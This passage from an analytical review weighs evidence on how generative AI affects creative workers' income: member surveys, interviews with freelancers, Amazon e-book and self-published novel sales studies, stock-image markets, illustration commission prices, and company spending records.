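People who leave the field also drop out of the average, just as Hui and colleagues could not see closed Upwork accounts. If three of ten illustrators lose all their work and take jobs in shops, a survey that classifies people by current occupation will count only the other seven. The loss would appear only in the employment figures, where Makridis's findings are least settled.

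The data also end in 2024, before the rapid progress that AI agents have made on the Remote Labor Index.

### Lost commissions and who reports them

A magazine with three staff designers might commission 50 illustrations a year from freelancers at $500 each. If it starts making 30 of them with an image generator, illustrators lose $15,000 a year, but neither the magazine's payroll nor the number of job adverts on Indeed changes. The household survey will show the loss only if some of those illustrators earn noticeably less or change occupation, and even then it won't show the cause. For many writers and artists, official employment data would therefore look healthy for some time after their commissions had started to fall.

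Associations of authors and illustrators survey their members about lost work, and these surveys can catch the commissions that payrolls miss. But respondents are self-selected, and members who have lost work to AI have more reason to take part.

Suppose an association has 10,000 members, and 1,000 of them have lost a commission to AI. If a fifth of those 1,000 answer its survey, and a twentieth of the other 9,000 do, it receives 650 responses, 200 of which report a loss. The association would then report that 31% of members have lost work to AI, when the true figure is 10%. Readers need the response rate, 6.5% here, to judge how large this kind of error could be.

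The bias can also run the other way, because people who have given up illustration have probably let their membership lapse and so never got the questionnaire. Respondents also usually don't know why a regular client has stopped calling, since few clients explain. The client may be using AI or may have lost its budget.

A survey that asks the same people for their income every year is more reliable than one that asks whether AI has hurt them. The answers don't depend on what respondents think caused any loss of income, and researchers can see who has dropped out.

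Interviews can show how a loss happens but not how common it is. The most detailed ones about freelancing are in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, which interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Twenty-one said they used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 said both.

Eleven of the 16 thought AI was replacing people other than themselves. Some named beginners or those who had not kept up their skills. Others named people doing basic jobs, such as banners and simple logos, or people in a different line of work. A web developer, for example, thought AI was very bad for graphic designers and content writers but saw plenty of demand for websites.

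One 24-year-old participant, who had left graphic design because of AI, described an unwritten rule among fellow freelancers that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars. The rule had collapsed, and logos were going for one, two or three dollars. He mainly blamed newcomers who underbid, and only then AI and template websites such as Canva.

A woman who does social media marketing said that clients offer her less than she asks and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." A client may be bluffing or wrong about what AI can do, but the price still falls if she can't afford to risk losing the work. Exposure scores can't capture this effect, which can lower prices before any client has replaced anyone.

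A few clients wanted more skilled workers. One developer said that clients now build 60 to 70% of a program with AI, get stuck, and need a fairly senior person to finish it. This fits the shift on Upwork from simple scripts to software testing.

The study has severe limits. Twenty-five of the 30 participants were students, the researcher recruited participants through personal networks and Facebook groups, and only three described price pressure directly. None said that using AI had lowered their own prices. The interviews suggest a plausible mechanism for the falling earnings that Hui and colleagues measured on Upwork, but they do not show how common it is.

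Freelancers in Nairobi report similar experiences. In *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 of them and interviewed 20 about writing, transcription, virtual assistance and software work. They described growing competition and changes in how they do their jobs. Latif also notes that freelancers spend many unpaid hours on their work, which studies of paid contracts leave out. AI can shorten those hours too, and in Latif's model this offsets part of the lost income.

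The sociologists Caitlin Petre and Julia Ticona spent a year interviewing book authors, screenwriters, voice actors and visual artists in the United States. In *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, they report a fear close to the Bangladeshi marketer's experience, that employers will use AI as a pretext to cut jobs even where its work is poor. Larry J. Cohen, a television writer on a union's AI task force, thinks studios may adopt mediocre tools for fear of being left behind. Petre and Ticona connect this to an old finding in sociology that organisations tend to copy each other when they face a technology they poorly understand. If they are right, creators could lose work because employers imitate each other, and some employers may later regret it. This is hard to check from interviews with the people who fear it, because the account includes little from employers.

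Their other concern, the loss of entry-level work, matches the payroll figures more closely. The illustrator Karla Ortiz supported herself early on by colouring comics and making art for video game companies, and says that people starting out today can't find those jobs because the employers use AI. Ortiz came from a lower-middle-class family in Puerto Rico and could not have become an artist without that income. Experienced illustrators may keep their clients for years, as experienced developers have kept their jobs, and the shortage of people trained to replace them would show up only later.

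## Sales records for books and stock images

Sales records cover some of the work that payroll records leave out. A self-published novelist has no employer, but Amazon ranks each e-book by how well it sells. Stock image sites, which license ready-made pictures to companies and journalists, show which pictures have sold. Researchers can therefore see whether people buy AI-made works as they enter a market, and what happens to everyone else's sales.

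### Three million new e-books a year

Reimers and Waldfogel counted new English-language e-books on Amazon, which sells about two-thirds of the world's e-books, by searching 30 categories month by month. About 100,000 came out each month from 2020 to mid-2022, and more than 300,000 were coming out each month by late 2025. Practical non-fiction grew fastest. Nine times as many travel books came out in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022, but only three times as many romances.

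The researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through an AI detector from the company Pangram to find out how many contained AI text. It flagged almost nothing published from 2020 to 2022, before authors had ChatGPT. The sample included nearly 10,000 books from those years, so the detector probably doesn't often mistake human prose for AI text. It flagged 53% of the books from 2025. The growth in releases suggests a similar figure. If every 2025 release above the 2022 total were AI-made, those books would be 58% of the year's releases.

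By these estimates, new books without detected AI text rose from 1.29 million in 2022 to 1.45 million in 2025, while those with it rose from almost none to 1.6 million. The detector can miss some books that contain AI text. For example, Reimers and Waldfogel tested only the preview, so a book with an opening written by a person and the rest written by a model would be classified as human.

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so the study used the number of reader ratings, adjusted for time on sale, to measure how widely people read a book. Ratings are a rough substitute for sales. In an older dataset that has both, their correlation is about 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after seven months. By this measure, AI books were read 61% less than human books from the same category and month. They also ranked lower in sales.

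Most of the gap in use between AI and human books comes from which authors use AI. In a sample from eight narrower categories, authors who first published after 2022 used AI in more than 40% of their books, and authors with earlier books used it in about 10%. Among authors with earlier books, the more successful ones used it less. In 2023, AI books in this sample drew 89% less use than human books, but only 35% less when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author. By 2025 these gaps had shrunk to 78% and 29%, probably because the models had improved.

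Some of the new titles have hardly any readers. In the January version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel found that the tenth most prolific author in those categories published about 20 books a year until 2022 and more than 100 in 2025. One author had 456 titles with a combined 37 ratings.

### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel have sharply cut their estimate of AI's benefit to readers. In January 2026, they estimated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus from books by 24% if output doubled and 53% if it tripled. They compared two hypothetical markets, one containing only books released in 2020–22 and the other only books released in 2023–25. With equal numbers of books, readers were 13% worse off in the second market because the average book was less appealing. With the actual numbers, 3.6 million and 6.7 million, they were 21% better off.

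That method counted every change between the two periods as an effect of AI. To simulate a tripling, Reimers and Waldfogel drew books at random from all the 2023–25 releases, and their later detection results imply that about 60% of those were human-written. The simulated market therefore had nearly twice as many human-written books as the 2020–22 market, although the real number had grown by only about 12%. The extra human-written books probably explain much of the January figure, because people read them far more than AI-written ones.

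*How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by the paper's publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives intermediate estimates. The gain is about 5% with the actual numbers of books and 10% if output triples. The loss from lower quality, measured with equal numbers of books, is still 13%, so the change must come from a lower value on having more titles.

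In the May revision, Reimers and Waldfogel address a simpler question, which is how much consumer surplus readers would lose if a given year's new books with detected AI text were removed. They calculated that these books raised consumer surplus by 7.2% in 2025.

Their formula makes consumer surplus proportional to ln[1 + (Σe^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)], where δ is a book's quality and σ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer σ is to 1, the more likely someone who can't get one new book is to pick another new book instead of doing something else. At σ = 0 the formula reduces to the simpler one from the entry model. Reimers and Waldfogel set σ at 0.443, an estimate from their earlier work. The gain for 2025 would be 9.8% at σ = 0.25 and 3.2% at σ = 0.75.

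One can work back from these gains to the share of reading that went to AI books. Surplus rises roughly in line with total use raised to the power 1 − σ when new books are a small part of the whole market, as they are here. If AI books had 12% of the use, adding them to the other 88% would multiply surplus by (1/0.88)^0.557, or about 1.07. The same calculation gives the shares for earlier years.

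| Year | New e-books | AI books' share of titles | Gain in consumer surplus | AI books' implied share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 3.3% | 6% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 7.2% | 12% |

The 7.2% may still be too high. Some authors who used AI would have written a book without it, but the calculation counts their books as part of the gain from AI. Every title also adds to the sum in the formula, so useless books can never make readers worse off, although in reality they take time to sort through. And the percentage applies only to the surplus from that year's new releases, so the gain is a smaller fraction of what readers get from all books, including older ones.

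In the newest version, Reimers and Waldfogel write that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly". They also replaced "quality" with "usage" in the title, which is more accurate because a count of ratings measures how many people read a book, not how good it is.

The gains also come from less popular books. In the May revision, faster growth in releases made no detectable difference to the 200 most-read new books in each category each month, but it improved the books ranked below them. The entry model predicts roughly this pattern, with little change at the very top. The January paper estimates that the typical book ranked 100th in its category and month sells 686 copies in five years, and the typical book ranked 1,000th sells 57. AI seems to have given readers more books with small followings but few, if any, additional best sellers.

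### Novels with sales figures

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses daily sales and prices, which Reimers and Waldfogel lacked. One of the five biggest publishers supplied the records, which cover at least 95% of e-book sales on Amazon. Publishers have an interest in evidence that AI harms the book market, but the researchers chose their sample without looking at the content of the books.

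The sample is 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, drawn at random within genres such as romance, crime and fantasy. It excludes titles that had never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million. This removes most books that nobody buys, so AI books should look more successful in the sample than among all new releases.

They ran the full text of each novel, rather than a preview, through Pangram's detector, which splits the text into passages and labels each one. They grouped the novels by the share of passages not labelled as human-written. The table gives each group's share of titles and its share of sales and revenue around launch.

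| Share of text flagged | Titles | Copies sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% ("substantial AI text") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

A novel with substantial AI text earned about half as much as one with none. Such novels were also rarer among the best sellers, making up 10% of the top 5%.

AI novels' share of copies sold rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, while the share held by novels with no AI text fell to about 60%. The sample includes only novels released since January 2023, so AI novels' share of all e-book fiction sales, which include older books, must be smaller.

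Some AI novels sell well. The most successful sold 80,431 copies for $643,000, and each of the top 15 brought in at least $220,000 in its first year, before Amazon's cut. But most authors who tried AI did not publish faster. Of the 824 whom Chakrabarty and colleagues followed, 311 published more books a month after their first AI novel than before it. Among the 385 who released more AI novels, 287 increased their output, and the most productive quarter of this group wrote about 60% of the additional AI novels.

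In Pangram's own tests, the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.04%, but a single flagged passage is enough to remove a novel from the group with no AI text. If a novel has 200 passages and each carries that risk independently, about 8% of entirely human novels will have at least one passage wrongly flagged. The middle group probably contains some of these novels. Chance errors are very unlikely to push a human novel past the 25% cutoff, but heavy polishing with AI might. The group above the cutoff has 15% of titles and 7.1% of revenue if the cutoff is 50%, and 24.9% of titles and 15.2% of revenue if it is 10%. Its share of revenue is well below its share of titles at every cutoff.

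Missed AI text is harder to rule out. In the blind comparisons of short excerpts, a leading detector missed nearly everything that fine-tuned models wrote. Pangram's detector has improved since, but text from a model fine-tuned on an author's favourite novelist may still pass as human. Both book studies use Pangram and would share any blind spot it has, so their agreement that AI text is widespread is not fully independent evidence.

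Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried to explain why some AI novels sell. They measured how much of each book consists of rare expressions, phrases of at least five words that occur in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. An example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such phrases made up 41.6% of the text in the 200 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, 37.2% in the 200 top-earning novels with none, and 19.1% in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. Among the AI novels, those with more of these phrases earned more.

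This fits the idea that AI novels succeed by recombining existing fiction, but it does not show that they copied any particular book. Human authors of popular self-published novels reuse such phrases almost as much, so genre conventions may explain much of the overlap.

### Revenue per book

Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the total number of novels released in the study's sample grew 38-fold, the number selling in a quarter grew 19-fold, and quarterly revenue grew 9-fold. Quarterly revenue per selling novel therefore fell by more than half, though all of these figures are hard to interpret.

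Most of this could happen in an unchanged market, because the sample starts out empty in January 2023. Suppose 100 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter, $500 in its second and $20 in every quarter after that. In the first quarter of the study, 100 novels earn $100,000, or $1,000 each. In the thirteenth, 1,300 novels earn $172,000, or $132 each. The number of novels in the sample has grown 13-fold and revenue per novel has fallen by 87%, even though each new novel earns as much as earlier ones did at the same age.

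Chakrabarty and colleagues solve this problem with a fixed launch window. For each novel, they add up the revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days after release, then compare novels released in different years. In the example, every novel would have launch revenue of $1,000 regardless of its release year, so the comparison would correctly show no decline.

In the real data, revenue per novel that sold at least one copy was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight when only novels with no AI text were counted. The second result matters more because many poorly selling AI novels would lower the overall average even if human authors earned as much as before.

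The data do not show that AI caused the decline. Revenue per novel rose for all three groups in 2024, although AI novels were also multiplying that year, so something else must have a large effect on sales. According to Reimers and Waldfogel, the number of human-written e-books on Amazon also grew by about a fifth between 2024 and 2025, and this added competition could lower revenue per book even without AI.

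The membership of the group with no AI text may also have changed, which can move the group's average even if no individual's earnings change, as with average budgets on freelance sites. If a top earner starts using AI for a few passages, that author leaves the group and its average falls. This is less of a worry because Reimers and Waldfogel found that successful authors are the least likely to use AI. If less successful authors switch instead, the average for the remaining authors would rise and hide part of any fall in their earnings.

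Chakrabarty and colleagues' main evidence that AI is the cause comes from the one exception among the eight genre groups. Revenue per novel with no AI text rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the group that AI reached latest and least. A general slump in self-publishing should have affected this group too. But one group is weak evidence, and a surge of interest in fantasy for other reasons would produce the same pattern.

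They also found that novels with no AI text held 88% of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the fewest AI novels, and 63% in those with the most. This difference does not show that sales of human novels fell, because the number of places is fixed and AI novels will take more of them as their number grows. The top 25 also ranks only the sampled novels and is not Amazon's own chart. Science fiction supplies 3% of the sample, or about a dozen novels a month, so at first nearly every sampled novel in that genre had a place in its top 25.

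Human novels' lead over AI novels in share of sales is 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles are in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. One might expect this when authors are paid from a shared royalty pool, but the researchers compare only a handful of genres and do not treat the difference as an effect of the subscription.

### Have human authors lost out?

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were active before it arrived, while Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the mass arrival of AI books has depressed sales of human-written ones. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies measure.

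Reimers and Waldfogel counted releases by authors who had first published between 2010 and 2022, and found that these authors' output rose from 2024 onwards. The count reflects authors who gave up, since their missing books lower the total. But the newest version of the paper reports that output without AI was stable, so the increase must be books with AI text. The count also leaves out income. A novelist who used to earn $6,000 a year from two books and now earns $5,400 from three counts as more productive, even though their income fell by 10%.

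Reimers and Waldfogel also found that people read the typical human-written book as much in 2025 as before, which is harder to reconcile with falling revenue per novel. The results may differ because the two teams calculate averages differently. Suppose 99 novels earn $100 each and one hit earns $90,100, for a mean of $1,000. If the hit's revenue halves, the mean falls to about $550. Reimers and Waldfogel average the logarithm of use, which gives the hit little weight, and by that method the fall would be less than 1%. Chakrabarty and colleagues use the ordinary mean, so the decline they found could come mainly from the best-selling novels.

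The studies also cover different books. Reimers and Waldfogel include every kind of e-book, from cookbooks to novels by major publishers, while Chakrabarty and colleagues look only at self-published genre fiction, where AI competition is probably stronger. Authors might also have cut their prices, which would reduce revenue without reducing readership.

There is good evidence that established authors have kept writing, and fairly good evidence that new human-written novels in most self-published genres earned less at launch in 2025 than in 2023. The evidence on how much AI is responsible for that drop is much weaker. A better test would track the same authors' total yearly income from before 2022 onward, and compare authors in genres with many AI books to authors in genres with few. Neither team did this, and Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample cannot be used for it because it contains nothing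 published before 2023.

Relying on Amazon alone is a smaller weakness, given its share of the e-book market. The surge in new books took time to appear in other records, though. New ISBNs, the codes that identify published books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite figures showing that self-published titles with ISBNs then rose by almost 39% in 2025, to more than 3.5 million.

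### Stock images, where AI could enter only some markets

Stock images allow a sharper test, because one large site let AI images into some of its markets and kept them out of others (Goldberg and Lam 2025, *Generative AI in Equilibrium*). In December 2022 the site announced that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site continued to ban AI from "editorial" images, which show real brands or illustrate the news, because of concerns about copyright.

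Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a market. They collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 keywords, of which 395 were brand names such as Starbucks and the rest were ordinary terms such as "tennis ball". They used difference-in-differences to compare the ordinary markets with the brand-name ones before and after the change.

This design avoids two problems in the book studies. The researchers do not need their own detector, because the site checks for AI images and suspends artists who lie about them. Prices are also the same for every image and did not change, so artists gain little by hiding their use of AI, and price cuts cannot explain a change in sales.

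The latest estimates come from an abstract in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), at Northwestern University.

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

These estimates imply that a market that used to sell 100 images would sell 182 after the change, 72 made without AI and 110 made with it. If AI images caused the whole loss of 28, about a quarter of their sales crowded out sales of other images, and the rest were purchases that would not have happened otherwise. The site and its customers gain, while artists who work without AI lose more than a quarter of their sales.

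The number of artists fell by almost the same percentage as sales, so the artists who remained sold about as many images each as before. Those who left bore most of the loss. Not all of them stopped working, because the count also excludes artists who switched entirely to AI images. Goldberg and Lam measure quality by how well an image's features predicted sales before AI arrived. By this measure, average quality rose by 10% overall and by 2% among images made without AI. They take the 2% rise as a sign that weaker artists left.

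The estimates have changed between versions of the paper, though the estimated loss to human artists is fairly stable. The 2025 estimates convert to a 48% rise in total sales and a 32% fall in sales of images made without AI. The 2025 version also emphasised that AI had brought more variety, while the newer one emphasises that AI images tend to have similar characteristics, which may limit their value to buyers.

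The timing raises a harder problem. In the 2025 version, sales of images made without AI had already fallen by about 13% in the six months between the announcement and the policy's start, so competition from AI images on the site cannot have caused that drop. Goldberg and Lam suggest that artists left in anticipation, which made the site less attractive to buyers. Buyers may instead have begun making their own pictures with image generators. That would reduce sales of generic tennis ball pictures more than sales of news photographs of a Starbucks, so the method would wrongly attribute the loss to the site's policy. AI would still be the cause, but banning AI images from the site would not have prevented the loss.

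The sales measure is also indirect. Goldberg and Lam could see only whether an image had ever sold, and recent images have had less time to sell, so the measure would understate the overall growth in sales. Before AI arrived, 82% of new images in a typical brand-name market sold, compared with 24% in an ordinary one. If ordinary images also sell more slowly, the measure would exaggerate their decline.

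Finally, AI images may have affected the comparison group too. Artists who gave up on generic pictures could have moved into editorial ones, and buyers drawn in by AI images might have licensed a few brand pictures. Either would make the ordinary markets look worse by comparison. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with a comparison group chosen to reduce this problem and got largely the same results.

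Evidence from a second image site makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one company. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, where illustrators post anime and manga-style art. After AI image generators launched, illustrations received fewer bookmarks, and illustrators who drew characters from franchises flooded with AI images, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads most. The lost attention matters because illustrators need an audience to earn money.

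Images thus show more crowding out than books. One reason may be that a company looking for a picture of a tennis ball does not care who made it, while many readers follow particular authors. But illustrators on Pixiv also have followers, so loyalty cannot be the whole explanation.

The losses are uneven within the image market too. In the 2025 version, production of non-AI images fell by about 17% in markets where most pictures show people, compared with 23% elsewhere. The site requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture. This is a burden for photographers but may protect them, because nobody can sign for an AI image that resembles a real person. Small, specialised markets lost the most, with production shifting almost entirely to AI.

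Some artists are looking for subjects that AI images do not yet cover. Goldberg and Lam find that people who work without AI have moved into niches. Kim and colleagues find that the most exposed illustrators now avoid the tags common on AI images and draw characters from a wider range of franchises.

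## Evidence on prices

The stock image site in Goldberg and Lam's study charged the same for every picture throughout the study period, so competition from AI could not lower its prices. Elsewhere, buyers can come to pay less for a picture or text in three ways. An illustrator may cut the price of a drawing from $100 to $50. A client may stop ordering drawings and generate them for a few cents each. Or an agency may sell access to its whole library for $30 a month, so a client who needs 20 pictures that month pays $1.50 for each.

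These changes affect the illustrator very differently. Halving the price raises the illustrator's income if orders more than double, but a client who generates the drawings pays the illustrator nothing. Under a subscription, the illustrator's income depends on how the agency divides the fees. Price records mostly capture price cuts, and researchers have to trace the other changes through company spending and agencies' accounts.

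### Cheaper commissions after an image model leaked

Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied a market where AI arrived suddenly. In October 2022, NovelAI began selling a service that generates anime-style images for $10 to $25 a month. Three days later, hackers stole and published the model, and tutorials on how to run it for free soon spread on Chinese social media. Zhang and colleagues argue that Chinese illustrators had faced no AI competition until then, because policy, language and payment barriers kept foreign tools out.

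Their data are 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023 on Mihuashi, a site where clients post a commission with a price range and choose among the artists who apply. They compared orders for "tachie", full-length drawings of standing characters, with orders for wallpapers. The leaked model could make tachie, but they thought it could not make wallpapers well.

The average price of tachie reportedly fell by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%. These figures cannot all be right, because a 64% fall in price and a 121% rise in orders would have reduced revenue by about 20%. The error comes from reading changes in logarithms as percentages, which works only when the changes are small. Correctly converted, the price fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%. If the lower price caused all the extra orders, the price elasticity of demand was about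 1.9.

The table converts their other estimates in the same way.

| Orders for character drawings | Price | Number of orders | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −47% | +235% | +76% |
| Completed orders only | −39% | +223% | +97% |
| For commercial use | −9% | +48% | +34% |
| For personal use | −63% | 19-fold | 7-fold |

Most of the growth came from people who wanted a cheap drawing for themselves. The 19-fold rise amounts to only about 130 extra orders a week, which implies that the market started with fewer than ten. These new customers also explain much of the fall in the average price. If a market with ten orders at 1,000 yuan gains ten more at 200 yuan, the average falls to 600 yuan even though no artist is paid less than before.

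Existing artists gained most of the new business. Those who had registered before the leak won 97% of completed orders and 98% of the revenue, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that artists should embrace AI. But the data end less than five months after the leak, which gave newcomers little time to build a reputation. Existing artists might also have used the leaked model. Artists who earned 39% less per order earned more per hour only if they spent more than 39% less time on each drawing, which the study did not measure.

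The recorded price is the lowest amount in the client's posted range, so an order offering 50 to 200 yuan counts as 50. It measures what clients hoped to pay, which may differ from what artists received.

The statistical evidence is weak because the study compares only one affected market with one unaffected market. Its method gives a margin of error of about two quadrillionths for the fall in price, which shows that the calculation breaks down with two groups. If a popular new game had increased demand for character drawings that autumn, the study could not have distinguished its effect from that of AI.

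Illustrators on Pixiv fared worse, losing attention and posting less after an image generator launched. Kim and colleagues found that comic artists there suffered less, because a comic needs a consistent style across panels. The results from the two sites may be compatible, since Mihuashi's artists draw to order and revise their work when clients ask. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clients still needed artists because AI could not make small changes to a picture. That was reasonable in early 2023, but image models can now revise pictures on request, so the boom may not have lasted.

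Clients could also leave and use a cheap AI tool instead. Cheung's *Is the panic over AI art overblown?* describes a Chinese freelancer whom a company hired to draw 65 character sketches for novels at 120 yuan ($17.70) each. The company liked the first draft and paid for it, then replaced the freelancer with an AI tool a few days later. A record of prices paid would include the agreed 120 yuan but not the loss of the rest of the order, worth up to 7,680 yuan.

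### Companies that stopped buying

Records of companies that buy creative work can show such losses. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a provider of company cards and bill payment, to track spending by thousands of American businesses from 2021 to 2025. It covers firms that bought from freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022.

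The marketplaces' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66% in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic, the only AI companies in the study, rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had bought from marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 bought nothing from them three years later.

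To estimate how much AI spending replaced each dollar of freelance work, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on marketplaces with firms that had used them least. The most reliant group spent about $0.03 on AI for each $1 it cut from marketplace spending. The figure for the middle group was $0.30, but it was statistically distinguishable from zero only in the final quarter. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

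The $0.03 figure is approximate. Relative to the least reliant firms, the most reliant ones cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points and raised AI's share by 0.8 points, or about five cents of added AI spending for each dollar cut from marketplaces. Stevens also describes the savings as 20- to 25-fold, which implies four or five cents. The paper defines the most reliant group both as a quartile of firms and as firms that had devoted at least 75% of their spending to marketplaces, a threshold few ordinary companies would meet.

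Across the whole sample, AI's share of spending rose more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell. Most of the AI spending therefore went to uses other than replacing marketplace freelancers, such as tools for the firms' own programmers.

The three cents also don't cover the full cost of doing the work in-house. Stevens could not see the pay of staff who run the models, the cost of servers, or purchases from Google and Microsoft. Suppose a company cuts $10,000 of freelance work and spends $300 on AI. If its employees spend 100 hours writing instructions and checking results, at $40 an hour, the company saves $5,700, or 57%. Counting only the AI bill would put the saving at 97%.

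Some of the fall in marketplace spending would probably have happened without AI. The sample consists of firms that were buying in early 2022, and many companies use freelancers only occasionally. If each of 1,000 companies had an even chance of buying in any year, whatever it did before, about 500 would buy in 2022. About half of those would buy nothing in 2025, even though about 500 companies would still be buying overall. Real companies are more consistent, but occasional buyers must account for some of those that stopped. The most reliant firms were also already spending significantly more on marketplaces in late 2021 than in early 2022, so their spending had begun to fall before ChatGPT came out.

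The marketplaces' share also falls when other spending grows. Total marketplace spending began its sustained decline only in 2024, after the share had been falling for a while.

Some firms may have hired staff to do the freelancers' work. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked Ramp's spending data to workforce records for 21,559 American firms. The firms that spent most heavily on AI later increased employment by about 10% and entry-level employment by 12%, while light users showed no significant change. This does not prove that AI created the jobs, because growing companies may buy more AI. Either way, a company that is hiring junior staff may well have them write the blog posts that the company used to buy on Upwork.

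Ramp has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells spending-management software and uses its research to attract attention to its data. Ramp's post about the study, *AI's first substitution*, goes further than the paper. It says that companies are keeping or reinvesting the savings, which Stevens did not measure, and that "AI will create more roles than it destroys", for which it offers no evidence. The paper states that it does not show what will happen to total demand for labour. The paper's figures of 0.66% and 0.14% come from actual payments, so they are more trustworthy than its estimate of how much AI replaced each dollar.

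### Subscriptions to stock images

A client with a subscription pays nothing extra for another picture within the subscription's limits. Agencies were moving customers to subscriptions before image generators arrived, so a lower price per picture may not be due to AI. The agencies' accounts can still show whether the price per picture or the number of pictures is falling.

At Shutterstock, one of the largest agencies, it is the number. Shutterstock (2026) gives these figures for the second quarter:

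| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 1,073,000 | 951,000 | −11% |
| Revenue from subscribers | $108.0 million | $99.8 million | −8% |
| Paid downloads | 112.6 million | 98.7 million | −12% |
| Revenue per customer, previous 12 months | $266 | $292 | +10% |

Shutterstock's revenue per subscriber rose while its subscriber business shrank. It lost 122,000 subscribers and $8.2 million of quarterly subscriber revenue, or about $67 for each subscriber lost. The average subscriber had been paying about $101 a quarter. This could be because people on cheaper plans left or because those who stayed paid higher prices.

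The decline was faster in the third quarter. Subscribers were down 16% from a year earlier and paid downloads 19%, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026). The 33% fall in total revenue overstates the loss of picture buyers because it includes a 76% drop in the segment covering data and other services. Content revenue fell 19%, so content revenue per paid download was almost unchanged at about $1.74. A price statistic alone would have missed the fall in downloads. Two years earlier, Shutterstock had told investors that it saw no "material displacement" of its licensing business by AI, according to the trade publication Kaptur.

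The evidence from Getty Images, Shutterstock's main rival, is less clear. Getty's second-quarter *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that annual subscribers fell 25% over a year but paid downloads fell only 3%. Annual subscriptions rose from 53.5% to 58.8% of revenue, so income from them grew by about 7%. Getty is evidently keeping its big customers and losing small ones. According to Subscription Insider, management credited the growth to Premium Access, a subscription with nearly 100% revenue retention, and attributed weaker overall retention partly to changes at iStock, another Getty brand. Some of the lost subscribers may therefore have left because of Getty's own decisions.

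Getty's revenue from creative pictures, the kind AI can most easily replace, fell by 2.6% in that quarter, while revenue from editorial pictures of news, sport and entertainment rose by 9.2%. This fits the idea that clients cannot use AI to generate photographs of real events. But Subscription Insider's *Getty Images Q3* (2025) reports the opposite three quarters earlier, when creative revenue rose by 8.4% and editorial revenue fell by 3.7%. The figures vary too much between quarters for a single quarter to measure the effect of AI.

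The same caution applies to Getty's bankruptcy. On 21 October 2026, Getty filed for bankruptcy protection with a plan to eliminate more than $500 million of its roughly $1.46 billion in debt (Rijo 2026, *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*). A court hearing on the plan is due on 14 December.

Stout, in *Getty Images Chapter 11*, lists debt and legal bills first among the causes and says AI also eroded margins. The accounts support that order. In the second quarter Getty paid $110.9 million over a lawsuit by former holders of its warrants, which are rights to buy shares, and $62.9 million more in interest than a year earlier. Its revenue fell by only 2.5%, and it still made an operating profit. Getty's chief executive did blame generative AI for making it harder to win customers through search, according to StockStory's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Getty Images’s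 Q2 Earnings Call* (2026).

### E-books and words

AI gives a self-published author no direct reason to charge less for an e-book. An extra copy already cost almost nothing to supply, and the price that brings in the most revenue does not depend on how long the book took to write. AI lowers e-book prices only if authors compete harder for readers.

Sales records from Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues suggest that novels with substantial AI text sold for about 8% less per copy than novels with none. This estimate is based on each group's share of copies sold and revenue. The most successful AI novel averaged $8 a copy. The 8% gap could reflect shorter books or less-known authors, and it does not show whether human authors have had to cut their prices in response to AI novels.

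Commissioned writing is different because every order requires a new text. AI lowers the cost of each sale, so one would expect the price to fall too. The evidence here is much thinner. The Editorial Freelancers Association's rates per word describe only what its members charged in 2025, so they cannot show a trend. Siddiq and Zhang found that Upwork contracts shifted towards cheaper freelancers, which lowers the average amount clients pay even if no freelancer changes their rate.

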